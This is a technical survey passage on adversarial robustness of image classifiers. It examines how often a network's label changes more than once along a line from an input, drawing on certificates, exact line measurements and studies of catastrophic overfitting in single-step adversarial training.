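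Entesari and colleagues reduce the problem in two ways. They can train with the curvature bound as a penalty, and they compare the gradient at other points only with the gradient at x, instead of comparing every pair of points. The resulting "anchored" constant can be much smaller, and it is enough for the single-crossing argument, which only compares the slope at t with the slope at zero.

### Ruling out crossings between test points

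A Lipschitz bound limits the slope of the margin. It is weaker than a limit on curvature, but it also works for ReLU networks. Suppose the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance. If an evaluator can see the scores and finds a margin of v > 0 at some point, the label can't change within v/K of that point. The simplest certificate that Entesari and colleagues discuss applies this at the input, where the margin is M, to rule out adversarial examples within M/K in any direction.

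The bound can also close the gap between two test points. If they are a distance a apart and have positive margins v₁ and v₂, the margin between them can't go below (v₁ + v₂ − K·a)/2. No adversarial interval can hide there if

v₁ + v₂ > K·a

With both signs reversed, the same inequality rules out a hidden return to the original label between two adversarial points.

On the small network K is 2. Test points at 0 and 0.4 have margins of 1 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. K·a is only 0.8, so the label cannot change between them. Test points at 0 and 2 have margins that add up to 2, but K·a is 4, and the adversarial interval from 0.5 to 1.5 lies between them. In the scan that missed all 1,024 crossings, neighbouring margins add up to 1, while K·a is 1,024/512, or 2, so an evaluator who knew K would know that the 512 original labels don't rule out label changes between the test points.

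An evaluator can also use the bound to choose the step size. From a point with margin v, a step of v/K outwards can't pass the first crossing. On the small network with a loose bound of K = 4, each step covers half the remaining distance to 0.5, and nine steps bring the search to within 0.001 of the crossing. With K = 20, each step covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, and the search needs 59 steps to get as close. In both cases it approaches the first crossing. It is difficult to find a K that is both valid and reasonably tight. Multiplying the norms of the layers always gives a valid bound, but Entesari and colleagues point out that this bound is loose.

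A Lipschitz bound can't rule out extra label changes close to a crossing. The margin there is nearly zero, so however closely spaced the test points are, there is still a short stretch where, as far as the bound shows, the label might change three times instead of once. To rule this out, the evaluator needs to know that the margin falls throughout the stretch. The slope-and-curvature condition can show this for a smooth network, and ExactLine can show it for a ReLU network.

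### Random networks are nearly linear close to the input

Theorists have proved that some networks with random weights are close to linear over a substantial distance. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with one hidden layer, whose label is the sign of its output. The input x has n coordinates and length √n. With high probability, the output is at most about 1 in size, and the gradient's size doesn't shrink as n grows. One step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore changes the label, if the gradient stays nearly the same throughout the step.

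Most of the proof shows that it does. For smooth activations, the result holds for any width less than exponential in n. For ReLU units, the hidden layer must also be wider than the input by a factor of about log² n, and the maximum allowed width is lower. The perturbation is much smaller than the input. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the input has length about 55 and the perturbation has length about 1, up to a constant factor.

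In the smooth case, leaving out constants and logarithms, the margin M and slope s are about 1 and the curvature L is about 1/√n. The threshold s²/(2L) in the slope-and-curvature condition is therefore about √n/2, far above M, so the ray along the gradient has exactly one crossing before a distance of roughly √n. For ReLU networks, the second derivative isn't available, but Bubeck and colleagues show directly that the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its size at any distance well below √n. The margin therefore keeps falling along the gradient direction, and the label changes only once over that range.

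Both restrictions matter for an attack. In a random direction, the slope is typically about 1/√n of the gradient's size, so a linear extrapolation puts the crossing at a distance of about √n. The near-linear picture stops at that scale, where Bubeck and colleagues write that the landscape "might be very complicated". Hard-label attacks such as Sign-OPT start with random directions and long distances, so they start outside the range that the theorem covers.

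In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extend the result to any fixed number of layers. They show that the gradient barely changes within a ball around x, and that a step along the gradient changes the sign of the output. Relative to the input, the step's length is again about 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of n, however, a random network computes a nearly constant function, which has no nearby adversarial examples.

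The multi-layer theorem is best read as a statement about very large networks. With l hidden layers, the proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (C·l·log W)^(240l) units, where W is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Unless C is tiny, no network in use is nearly that wide. Such exponents often reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of the networks, and Bubeck and colleagues' experiments support the claim that gradient descent can find adversarial examples in random networks with several layers.

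A nearby adversarial example shows that the label first changes close to the input. Neither this nor linearity around the input limits how many times the label changes after that. The small network stays exactly linear well past its first label change, yet its original label returns farther along the line. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear once training has changed their weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine measurements on trained image classifiers suggest that many do not, even over the short distance of an FGSM step.

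## Label changes measured in ordinarily trained networks

### Gradient directions

Goodfellow and colleagues shifted a single MNIST image, a handwritten 4, forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction by varying amounts ε. The classifier was an ordinarily trained maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Its ten class scores were visibly piecewise linear in ε. The network gave the correct label only close to ε = 0, and the wrong labels farther out were stable over a wide range of ε. They concluded that adversarial examples occur in contiguous stretches of the line, "not in fine pockets".

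The plot covers one line through one image on one network. Its caption does not give the spacing between the tested values of ε, so the plot could miss a label that appears only over a narrow interval. The line also leaves the range of valid images, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and a sign step pushes many of them below 0 or above 1. Goodfellow and colleagues call the most distant inputs "rubbish". An attack that clips pixels to the valid range follows a different path.

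Even if every gradient direction looked like this one, that would not prove the single-crossing property, because the original label can return after a wide adversarial interval, as it does on the small three-ReLU network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a stronger version of the linear view, in which an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same linear piece of the network. They used ExactLine, which finds every bend in the scores along a segment. For each image, they counted the pieces on the way to an FGSM version with a different label, and on the way to a random perturbation of the same size. The networks were MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary training, with PGD adversarial training, or with DiffAI, a method that trains for provable robustness. For one of the two datasets, the number of pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction, divided by the number in the random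 direction, was:

| Training | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.38 |

The FGSM segments passed through many pieces, so the strong version of the linear view is false for these networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur make the stronger claim that adversarial directions are unusually non-linear. With ordinary training, the median image has 36% more pieces in the FGSM direction, but a quarter of the images have at least 1% fewer. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not state how many images they tested. Networks with PGD or DiffAI training had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input.

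Judging by its caption, however, Sotoudeh and Thakur's illustrated example appears to have one label change along an FGSM segment with many pieces. Their result is therefore compatible with the contiguous regions on the MNIST line.

They also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each later piece, and found an average difference of more than 250%. It is hard to infer label changes from this difference, which they take as further evidence against the linear view. The gradient's components in other directions can change without affecting the margin along the ray. The difference could also be large for an exactly linear model if they used the gradient of the loss, as FGSM does. For a two-class model with margin m and the usual loss log(1 + e^(−m)), the size of the loss gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). If m falls at a steady rate from 2 to −2, the average difference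 from the starting gradient is about 320%, even though the label changes only once.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured distances to the decision boundary along gradient directions. Their network classifies CIFAR-10 images as ships or planes. It has 12 hidden layers of smooth units, takes 200 wavelet coefficients of each image instead of its pixels, and reaches 84.05% accuracy on the test set. For each image, they used numerical optimisation to look for the closest flip point, which is the nearest input at which the two classes tie. They then searched for a tie along the gradient direction. On average, it was 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, the gradient direction left the range of valid images before it reached a tie.

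If no ratio is below 1, an average of 1.06 means that at most 6% of the ratios can be 2 or more, because a larger share would raise the average. So for this network, the gradient direction nearly always led to a boundary not much farther away than the nearest one. But the search recorded only one crossing per ray, so it does not show whether the ship label came back farther out.

The affine formula estimated the distance much less accurately than the search did. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, it gave about half the true distance, and for images farther away, its estimate was sometimes too short by a factor of 20 or more. In those cases, the margin fell far more slowly than its slope at the image suggested.

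In one of their examples, an attack that minimised the loss within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 overshot the boundary and ended 0.494 from the image. The straight line to that end point crossed the boundary much closer to the image. The closest flip point was 0.178 from the image, in a direction 12.7 degrees from the attack's.

### Random directions

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that a network's boundary near one data point looks different in different planes. The boundary is sharply curved in two of the cross-sections, flat in another, and very far from the point in a plane through two random directions. Like neural networks, linear classifiers are robust to random noise in high dimensions, and the paper takes this similarity as a sign that networks have simple boundaries near the data.

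The similarity is in the distance to the boundary, which does not determine how many times a ray crosses it. Curvature does not determine this either, because a ray can cross two flat sheets of the boundary one after the other.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the boundary in many random directions. They point out that earlier work, including Yanpei Liu, Xinyun Chen and others' 2017 study of transferable attacks, had looked only at low-dimensional slices around the gradient direction. They scan each direction coarsely, without a final bisection, and record which label appears at the first change.

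Distance is the root-mean-square change per pixel. The MNIST experiment used a convolutional network, 1,568 directions per image and a spacing of 0.02 between test points, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a wide ResNet, 1,000 directions and a spacing of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The C&W attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.82 on the same CIFAR-10 network, and an adversarial interval twice that wide could lie between two neighbouring test points. The spacing is fine enough to estimate typical distances in random directions, which are much longer, but thin adversarial intervals before the recorded crossing could be missed.

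The scan stopped at the first label change, so it could not detect a re-entry. He and colleagues used the distances to train a detector of adversarial examples, with up to 10,000 images from MNIST and 450 from CIFAR-10. That makes as many as 15 million rays from unmodified MNIST images alone.

The same study contains indirect evidence about the thickness of adversarial regions. A defence called region classification classifies 100 random points from a small cube around the input and outputs the majority label. He and colleagues tested it on adversarial versions of 100 images from each dataset. One attack was their own OPTMARGIN, which looks for a small perturbation that still causes misclassification after further small changes.

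| Attack | MNIST: average size | MNIST: majority correct | CIFAR-10: average size | CIFAR-10: majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OPTMARGIN | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| FGSM | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

The C&W examples lie just past the boundary, so random noise usually restores the correct label. The OPTMARGIN examples are only a little farther from the original images than the C&W examples on CIFAR-10, and about twice as far on MNIST, but most points around them have a wrong label. The FGSM figures include images on which FGSM failed, 9% on MNIST and 17% on CIFAR-10. These results fit the claim that adversarial examples don't lie in small pockets, and they cover 200 images instead of one.

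But they are weak evidence about thickness along a ray. The cube for MNIST lets each pixel change by up to 0.3, so a random point in it is typically about 4.8 from the centre in the ℓ2 norm but only about 0.17 from it along any one direction. If the cube were centred in a flat adversarial strip 0.25 wide, most of its points would therefore keep the wrong label. The average OPTMARGIN perturbation on MNIST has an ℓ2 length of about 4.4, so by comparison the original label could return almost immediately beyond the adversarial example, and region classification would still output a wrong label.

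At the far end of a long random ray, the input looks more like noise than like the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to an ordinarily trained MNIST network, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. It classified 45.3% of these as 5s and none as 8s. A CIFAR-10 network gave similar results on 1,000 noise images. Of its confident classifications, 49.7% were frogs, and none were airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks.

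If noise added to an image has a similar effect, a long random ray from a frog image will often end with the label it started with. If such a ray changes label along the way, it must later re-enter the frog region. A ray from a truck image will probably end with a wrong label, which could happen after one crossing or three. How often random rays re-enter their original class may therefore depend heavily on the class, though neither experiment measured this.

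### Why the kind of line matters

Fawzi and colleagues measured how strongly different kinds of perturbation line up with the directions in which the decision boundary curves, using two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the closest point on the boundary and computed the boundary's curvature there in all directions. It was almost flat in most directions.

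Where the decision boundary curved, it bent around the image more often than away from it. The original class's region is locally convex in the directions where it bent around the image. If the region were convex everywhere, a straight line that left it could not re-enter it, but the curvature was measured only close to one boundary point per image.

The few curved directions were similar from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues extracted 200 shared ones from a batch of 100 training images, out of 3,072 dimensions in total. They then calculated how much of a perturbation's length lies within these 200 directions:

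| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The random value matches what would be expected by chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.26. Adversarial perturbations are concentrated in the curved directions, to which the networks are also most sensitive, whereas the difference between two images lies mostly outside them. A straight line from one photograph to another could therefore cross few boundaries even if the rays that attacks follow cross many.

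### Segments between images with the same label

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether each class forms a single region by looking for paths between inputs that CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled the same. They used 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. One input was always a validation image. Depending on the setting, the other was a second validation image, an image from another class adversarially perturbed to get the first image's label, or random noise perturbed in the same way.

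The algorithm first checks sampled points along the straight segment between the two points in a pair. If any sampled point has a different label, the algorithm moves the segment's midpoint into the region, if it is not already there, and repeats the process on the two halves. It found a path for every pair, which is good evidence that the regions are connected.

However, a connected region need not be star-shaped. Whenever the algorithm has to bend the path between two points, the straight segment between them leaves the class and comes back, so the region is not star-shaped around either point. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate one pair whose straight segment passes through four other regions.

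They write that straight segments between validation images "overwhelmingly" stayed inside the region, but they don't report what share left it. They do report that, for networks trained on ImageNet, a random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time. This gives a lower limit on the share of segments that leave the region and re-enter it. A segment entirely within the region contributes only mixtures that keep the label, so at most about 80% of segments can stay inside, and at least about 20% must leave and return. The true share could be higher, because many segments might leave only briefly. If every segment spent a fifth of its length outside, mixtures would still keep the label 80% of the time.

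Yousefzadeh and O'Leary examined the segment between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set, using their network for ships and planes. They spaced the test points using a bound on how fast the network's output can change, aiming for points so close together that the output between neighbours would be almost linear. The segment stayed within the ship class for 89% of the pairs and crossed into the plane class and back for the other 11%.

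Images differ widely around that 11% average, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the probability of re-entry for any particular image. The least-connected ship had an unbroken segment to only 220 other ships. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 ships in its test set, and the network classified about 840 of them correctly if its overall accuracy applies to ships. On that assumption, about three-quarters of the segments from this ship to the other correctly classified ships had a re-entry.

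The ship region can be star-shaped around one of these images only if the network outputs "ship" along the entire line segment from that image to each of the others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not report such an image.

An attack would not normally follow any of these segments. Its goal is an input with a different label, so an untargeted attacker who starts from an image of a ship has no reason to move toward another image of a ship.

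### Segments between images with different labels

Hard-label attacks often start from a segment between the input and an image of another class. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that most lines between pairs of images look simple on their network, with both images far from the boundary and a single crossing between them, but they give no count. They also plot five unusual lines, chosen by hand, and note that multiple crossings are more common between test images than between training images. They recommend bisection as an easy way to find the closest flip point in a given direction, but it may not return the closest one on a line with multiple crossings.

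With only two classes, every label change on a line from a ship image crosses the boundary between ship and the other class. When a network has ten classes, a line between two images can also pass through classes that belong to neither. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) show this in *Closing the Gap* for a DenseNet-121 network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They blended eight randomly chosen images into various target images and followed the binary search that hard-label attacks use to find a boundary. Because the blended images are heavily distorted, the target class can border a third class instead of the original one.

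As in the affine example with three classes, the boundary that bisection finds then depends on whether it tests that the original label is gone or that the target label has appeared. Zimmer and colleagues show only selected steps of the search, so their figure does not show how many times the label changed between them.

The figure also conflicts with an assumption in the same appendix. To prove that these searches must pass through inputs with low confidence, Zimmer and colleagues assume that along the segment the target's probability rises and the original class's probability falls, both in S-shaped curves, and that all other classes are negligible. This assumption allows only one crossing, because a rising curve and a falling curve can meet only once. It also excludes the third classes that appear in the paper's examples. The conclusion holds without the assumption, though, because two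 classes that tie for the highest probability can have at most one half each.

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces on a related kind of segment, from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image. They did this to check integrated gradients, which explains a classification by averaging the network's gradient along this segment. They used ExactLine to compute the exact average, compared it with trapezoidal-rule estimates from evenly spaced points, and counted how many points the estimate needed to stay within 5% of the exact value.

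| Convolutional network | Average number of pieces | Average number of points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 223 |

A few hundred points or fewer were enough to average a gradient over thousands of pieces, although this excludes segments that needed more than 1,000 points. Most of the bends must therefore be slight or cancel each other out, which is some reason to expect far fewer label changes than the number of pieces would allow. A short adversarial interval is still possible, because an interval that takes up a thousandth of the segment has little effect on an average.

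### A band of "strong left"

The clearest re-entry in a trained network comes from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu advises a pilot how to turn when another aircraft comes near, and researchers have trained neural networks to produce this advice from inputs that include the other aircraft's distance and angle. Sotoudeh and Thakur took a head-on encounter, varied only the distance and used ExactLine to find the advice at every point on the line.

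ExactLine found a band of "strong left" on a stretch where the network otherwise advises "weak left". A plot of evenly spaced samples from the same line did not show the band, because it fell between two samples. The label changes from "weak left" to "strong left" and back along this line, so the line violates the single-crossing property.

Repeating the analysis on many lines showed further patches of strong turns within areas of weak ones. It also showed an area behind the aircraft where the network can advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left. The sampled version of this map missed most of these details as well.

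The change of advice within the band is not necessarily an error, since either advice could be correct at those distances. The example is also weak evidence of how common such bands are, because it is one line that Sotoudeh and Thakur chose to display, on a network with far fewer inputs than an image classifier. It does show that an ordinarily trained network can return to an earlier label along a natural direction, without any attack, and that a reasonable-looking scan can miss this.

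### Newer architectures

The image networks in these studies are fully connected or convolutional. None of the studies reports how often rays re-enter the original class on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. The rates above come from ImageNet networks from 2017 or earlier and from a small classifier for ships and planes, and both were measured along segments between images with the same label. They are a poor basis for estimating the rate on a current network or along the rays that attacks follow.

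Exact measurement is also harder on a transformer. ExactLine requires the scores to be piecewise linear, but transformers usually contain smooth activation functions and a softmax that computes how much the patches influence each other. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave smooth activations to future work and expect to handle them with linear approximations. Until then, an evaluator would have to sample each ray densely, which may miss thin intervals, or use bounds on slope and curvature, which may be too loose to help. A high attack success rate on transformers can't replace this measurement, because an attack succeeds as soon as it finds one wrong label within its budget, regardless of the labels farther along the ray.

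## Training that creates a second boundary along the attack direction

Some networks trained to resist FGSM misclassify an image after a short step along its FGSM direction but classify it correctly after a longer one. Researchers noticed this while investigating a sudden loss of robustness during training. Their experiments come closer than any on ordinarily trained networks to counting how often the correct label returns along an attack direction.

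### One training point per ray

Ideally, adversarial training would train the network on the highest-loss point within distance ε of each image. PGD approximates that point, but its repeated gradient calculations multiply the training computation by roughly ten. Single-step adversarial training uses FGSM instead, so it trains the network only on the point at the full distance ε along each image's gradient-sign direction.

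If an affine classifier labels both ends of a segment correctly, it also labels every point between them correctly, because its decision regions are convex. A neural network may not, and the single-step training loss contains no term for the points in between. On the small three-ReLU network with a budget of 2, the margin m is 1 at both ends of the FGSM step. The two-class loss log(1 + e^(−m)) is 0.31 at both ends but 1.31 in the middle of the adversarial interval. Single-step training would have little loss to reduce at the ends, while PGD training would use a point near t = 1 and raise the margin where it is negative.

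Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed a popular version, fast adversarial training, which adds random noise to the image before the FGSM step. They also found that it can fail abruptly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero, often within one epoch (a single pass through the training data), while accuracy against FGSM rises.

### Counting the labels that come back

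Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, connected this failure with what they call decision boundary distortion, in which a network resists the full-length perturbation but not a smaller one. To measure it, they take the set N of images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the full FGSM step. The distortion is

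d = (images in N with a wrong label somewhere between the two ends) / (all images in N)

Every image in the numerator has a re-entry, so d measures how often the single-crossing property fails among these images. Kim and colleagues estimate it by testing 100 points on each ray. Narrow adversarial intervals can fall between these points. N also leaves out rays on which the label returns and then changes again before the perturbation reaches its full length.

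In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Distortion on the training images appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy against PGD collapsed. Both problems disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, then returned for the rest of the run. With two multi-step methods, distortion stayed at zero throughout training. For those networks, whenever an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 left the label correct, so did every shorter one tested along the same direction. Hard-label attacks often search much farther than 8/255, which these measurements don't cover.

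Kim and colleagues also tracked one collapse over successive batches. As accuracy against PGD fell, the distortion rose and the squared length of the gradient reached about 35 times its earlier value. PGD's perturbations became smaller on average, which is what one would expect if PGD stops inside a nearby adversarial interval, as it does on the three-ReLU network. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports similar shrinkage with another multi-step attack. Even a two-step version of that attack, which fooled the network only 16% of the time, produced perturbations small enough to reveal the failure.

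At the end of fast adversarial training, the networks correctly classified 84.5% of unmodified test images and 95.1% of their FGSM versions, but only 0.1% after a 50-step PGD attack. The low PGD accuracy alone does not show re-entry, because PGD can find adversarial examples anywhere in the ball, not just on the FGSM ray. The distortion measure is better evidence because it tests only points on that ray.

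### Accuracy at different fractions of the step

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) measured how test accuracy varies with the length of the FGSM perturbation. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Catastrophic overfitting occurred around epoch 13.

Before the failure, accuracy fell as the perturbation grew. In epochs 14 and 15, it was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or roughly 1.6/255, and then rose towards full length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tracked accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the length, and after the failure it was always lowest at 20%.

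They then resumed training from epoch 12 and evaluated the network batch by batch, with 196 batches per epoch. The failure had several stages:

| Batches | Accuracy against 10-step PGD | Along the FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | still robust | longer steps do more damage |
| 140 to 392 | falls to zero | accuracy rises at all tested lengths and becomes almost equal |
| 392 to 784 | stays at zero | accuracy at 20% length falls and a new boundary appears |

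In the middle stage, the FGSM direction was no longer useful for attacks, although adversarial examples were close by in other directions. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli looked for them with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps towards the estimated boundary. DeepFool's perturbations became shorter during this stage but took more iterations to find, which suggests that the boundary was closer and more complicated.

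### What an average curve proves

The FGSM direction depends only on the gradient at the original image, so apart from clipping, all the perturbed versions of an image that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested lie on the same ray. We can therefore infer something about individual rays from average accuracies.

Let A(s) be the share of images with the correct label at a fraction s of the full length. Let W be the share that are wrong at 20% and correct at full length, and let R be the share that change the other way. Images that are correct at both lengths contribute equally to both accuracies, so

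A(1) − A(0.2) = W − R

Because R can't be negative, W is at least A(1) − A(0.2). If the network classifies all the images correctly before the attack, every image counted in W has re-entered its original class. The difference between the two accuracies is then a lower bound on the share of images that re-enter their original class.

Images that the network misclassifies from the start need separate treatment. Such an image may become correct for the first time at full length, which is not a return to an earlier label. A safe bound over all images subtracts the initial error rate:

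share with a re-entry ≥ A(1) − A(0.2) − (1 − A(0))

Suppose accuracy is 85% before the attack, 30% at 20% of the perturbation's full length, and 80% at full length. At least 50% of images then change from wrong to correct between the last two measurements. Only 15% were wrong at the start, so at least 35% go from correct to wrong and then re-enter the correct class. An evaluator can avoid this subtraction by plotting accuracy only for images that were correct at the start.

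Attacking only the images that a network classifies correctly makes a difference for networks that have failed in this way. When Kim and colleagues did this, accuracy under FGSM fell from 95.1% to 84.4%, so about 11 percentage points had come from images that FGSM corrected.

An average accuracy curve that falls steadily does not rule out re-entry. Suppose ten images all start with the correct label. At 20% length, three are wrong. At full length, those three are correct again, but four others are wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 70% and then to 60%, even though three images have a re-entry. Because 30% of the images are wrong at 20% length, at most 30% can be wrong there and correct later, but other images could be wrong at lengths nobody tested.

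### A similar collapse without the new boundary

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network on perturbations from a single DeepFool step. FGSM always moves by the full budget, whereas DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary and moves about 2% farther. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy against PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65.

This network had no new boundary along its training direction. After the failure, longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones along both the DeepFool and FGSM directions. The training attack had instead become weak because its distance estimates had shrunk. The network trained with FGSM, by contrast, had re-entries along both directions.

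The comparison suggests that a network can suffer catastrophic overfitting without a second boundary along the direction of the training attack. It relies on average accuracies and on cross-sections around individual images, so it does not rule out a second boundary on a minority of rays. But such a minority would be a poor explanation for why PGD accuracy falls to zero across the test set.

### Training on the first wrong point

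Kim and colleagues address this by looking for the adversarial interval during training. They compute the FGSM perturbation δ, divide it into c equal parts and check the network's label at each division. The network then trains on the image at the shortest tested step that gives a wrong label, or at the full step if every label is correct. If it misclassifies the unmodified image, it trains on that image instead.

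This coarse scan of the ray can miss narrow intervals. With three checkpoints, it would miss an adversarial interval running from 10% to 30% of the length. Even so, Kim and colleagues' 100-point measure stayed at zero throughout training with their method.

The checks need only forward passes, without gradients, so they add relatively little time. The table gives Kim and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 as percentages, with training time in hours. GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises differences between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

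| Training method | Unmodified images | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| GradAlign | 83.9 | 44.3 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 13.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, 3 checkpoints | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 34.8 | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 |

The remedy prevented the collapse but produced less robust networks than PGD training did. One likely reason is that the shortest step with a wrong label ends just past the boundary, where the loss is still moderate, so the training points are easier to fit than the worst point in the ball. Even a network with no re-entry along its FGSM rays can be vulnerable in other directions.

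Because the method uses shorter perturbations early in training, it might have worked just because it increased the attack strength gradually. Kim and colleagues tested this by running fast adversarial training with a budget that matched their method's average perturbation size in each epoch. That run still suffered catastrophic overfitting, so reducing the average length was not enough. Choosing the length for each image seems to matter.

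### Choosing the step size for each image

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found further evidence that some images cause the failure more easily than others. They sorted CIFAR-10 training images by average gradient length and used a step of 14/255 to provoke catastrophic overfitting. The 10% of images with the largest gradients failed first. Their average loss peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget, while the loss surface was less distorted for the 10% with the smallest gradients.

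Networks that Huang and colleagues trained on large-gradient images also failed at smaller step sizes than those they trained on small-gradient images. A large gradient can bring the first boundary crossing closer to the image, leaving more of the step after it where the original label could return. Huang and colleagues didn't measure crossings directly.

Their method sets each image's step size roughly in inverse proportion to a running average of that image's gradient length. In one test, it avoided the collapse with an average step of 10.8/255, larger than the fixed step of 8/255 used for comparison. It reuses gradients the attack has already computed, so it takes almost no extra time.

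When the training step has a fixed size, accuracy against PGD can collapse once the step passes a sharp threshold. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the evaluation budget at 8/255 and varied the length of the training step. The final network had 36.38% accuracy against PGD with a step of 5/255, but only 0.11% with a step of 6/255. The direction of the perturbation also mattered. They computed perturbations from a random start with a smaller step, then stretched them to the same ℓ2 length as ordinary FGSM perturbations. Training with these avoided the collapse when the initial step was at most three-quarters of the budget.

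Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli improved fast adversarial training by not clipping the perturbation back into the ball. This raised PGD accuracy at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56%, and raised the largest perturbation size at which training did not collapse from 8/255 to 11/255. They also tested whether perturbations need to take values throughout the ball or vary more between repetitions, but neither idea explained the failure.

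### Keeping the loss close to linear

FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear within the ball. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, therefore add a penalty based on

|loss at x + δ − loss at x − δ·∇(loss at x)|

where δ is the perturbation. This is the difference between the actual loss and its linear prediction. In their measurements, it increased abruptly when FGSM training failed and stayed negligible under TRADES, a multi-step method.

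The same comparison shows the re-entry on the three-ReLU network. Extrapolating linearly from the origin gives a margin of −3 at t = 2, but the actual margin is 1. A penalty at the endpoint alone does not guarantee a single crossing, because the margin could dip between the two ends and return to its predicted value at the endpoint.

Li and Yu's cross-section of a network trained with their method has no distorted interval. They report 44.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 44.1% for GradAlign and 32.2% for Kim and colleagues' method. When they removed the linearity penalty but kept the other parts of their method, accuracy against AutoAttack was still 42.2%. The penalty thus improved robustness in that experiment but wasn't needed to prevent the collapse.

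A later comparison includes more methods. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists these average accuracies against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% |
| Kim and colleagues | 38.33% |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.09% |
| N-FGSM, with stronger random noise | 47.77% |
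| GradAlign | 47.99% |
| Pan | 50.45% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% |

The benchmark selects the network from the epoch with the best validation robustness, which is usually before the collapse, so plain FGSM does not score zero. Kim and colleagues' remedy is only about one point better than stopping plain FGSM at the right time. Linearity penalties can also be unreliable. ELLE, which needs less compute than the GradAlign penalty, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so at least one run probably failed.

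Pan's own method keeps a running average of the network's weights. If validation accuracy against PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its previous best, training restarts from the average. None of four CIFAR-10 runs ended in collapse, but Pan notes that so few runs can't rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. The restart does not fix plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights also drift towards failure.

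### Changes inside the network

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for the failure in individual layers of a PreAct-ResNet18 trained with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The early layers changed first and most. Their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

Lin and colleagues then removed weights from the first five layers of a network that had already failed. Deleting the largest 10% reduced FGSM accuracy by 22% and raised PGD accuracy to only 2.65%, while deleting small weights had almost no effect. They conclude that a few large weights provide a shortcut that works against FGSM without giving real robustness. The experiment supports the claim about FGSM, but deleting the large weights restored little of the accuracy the network had lost against PGD.

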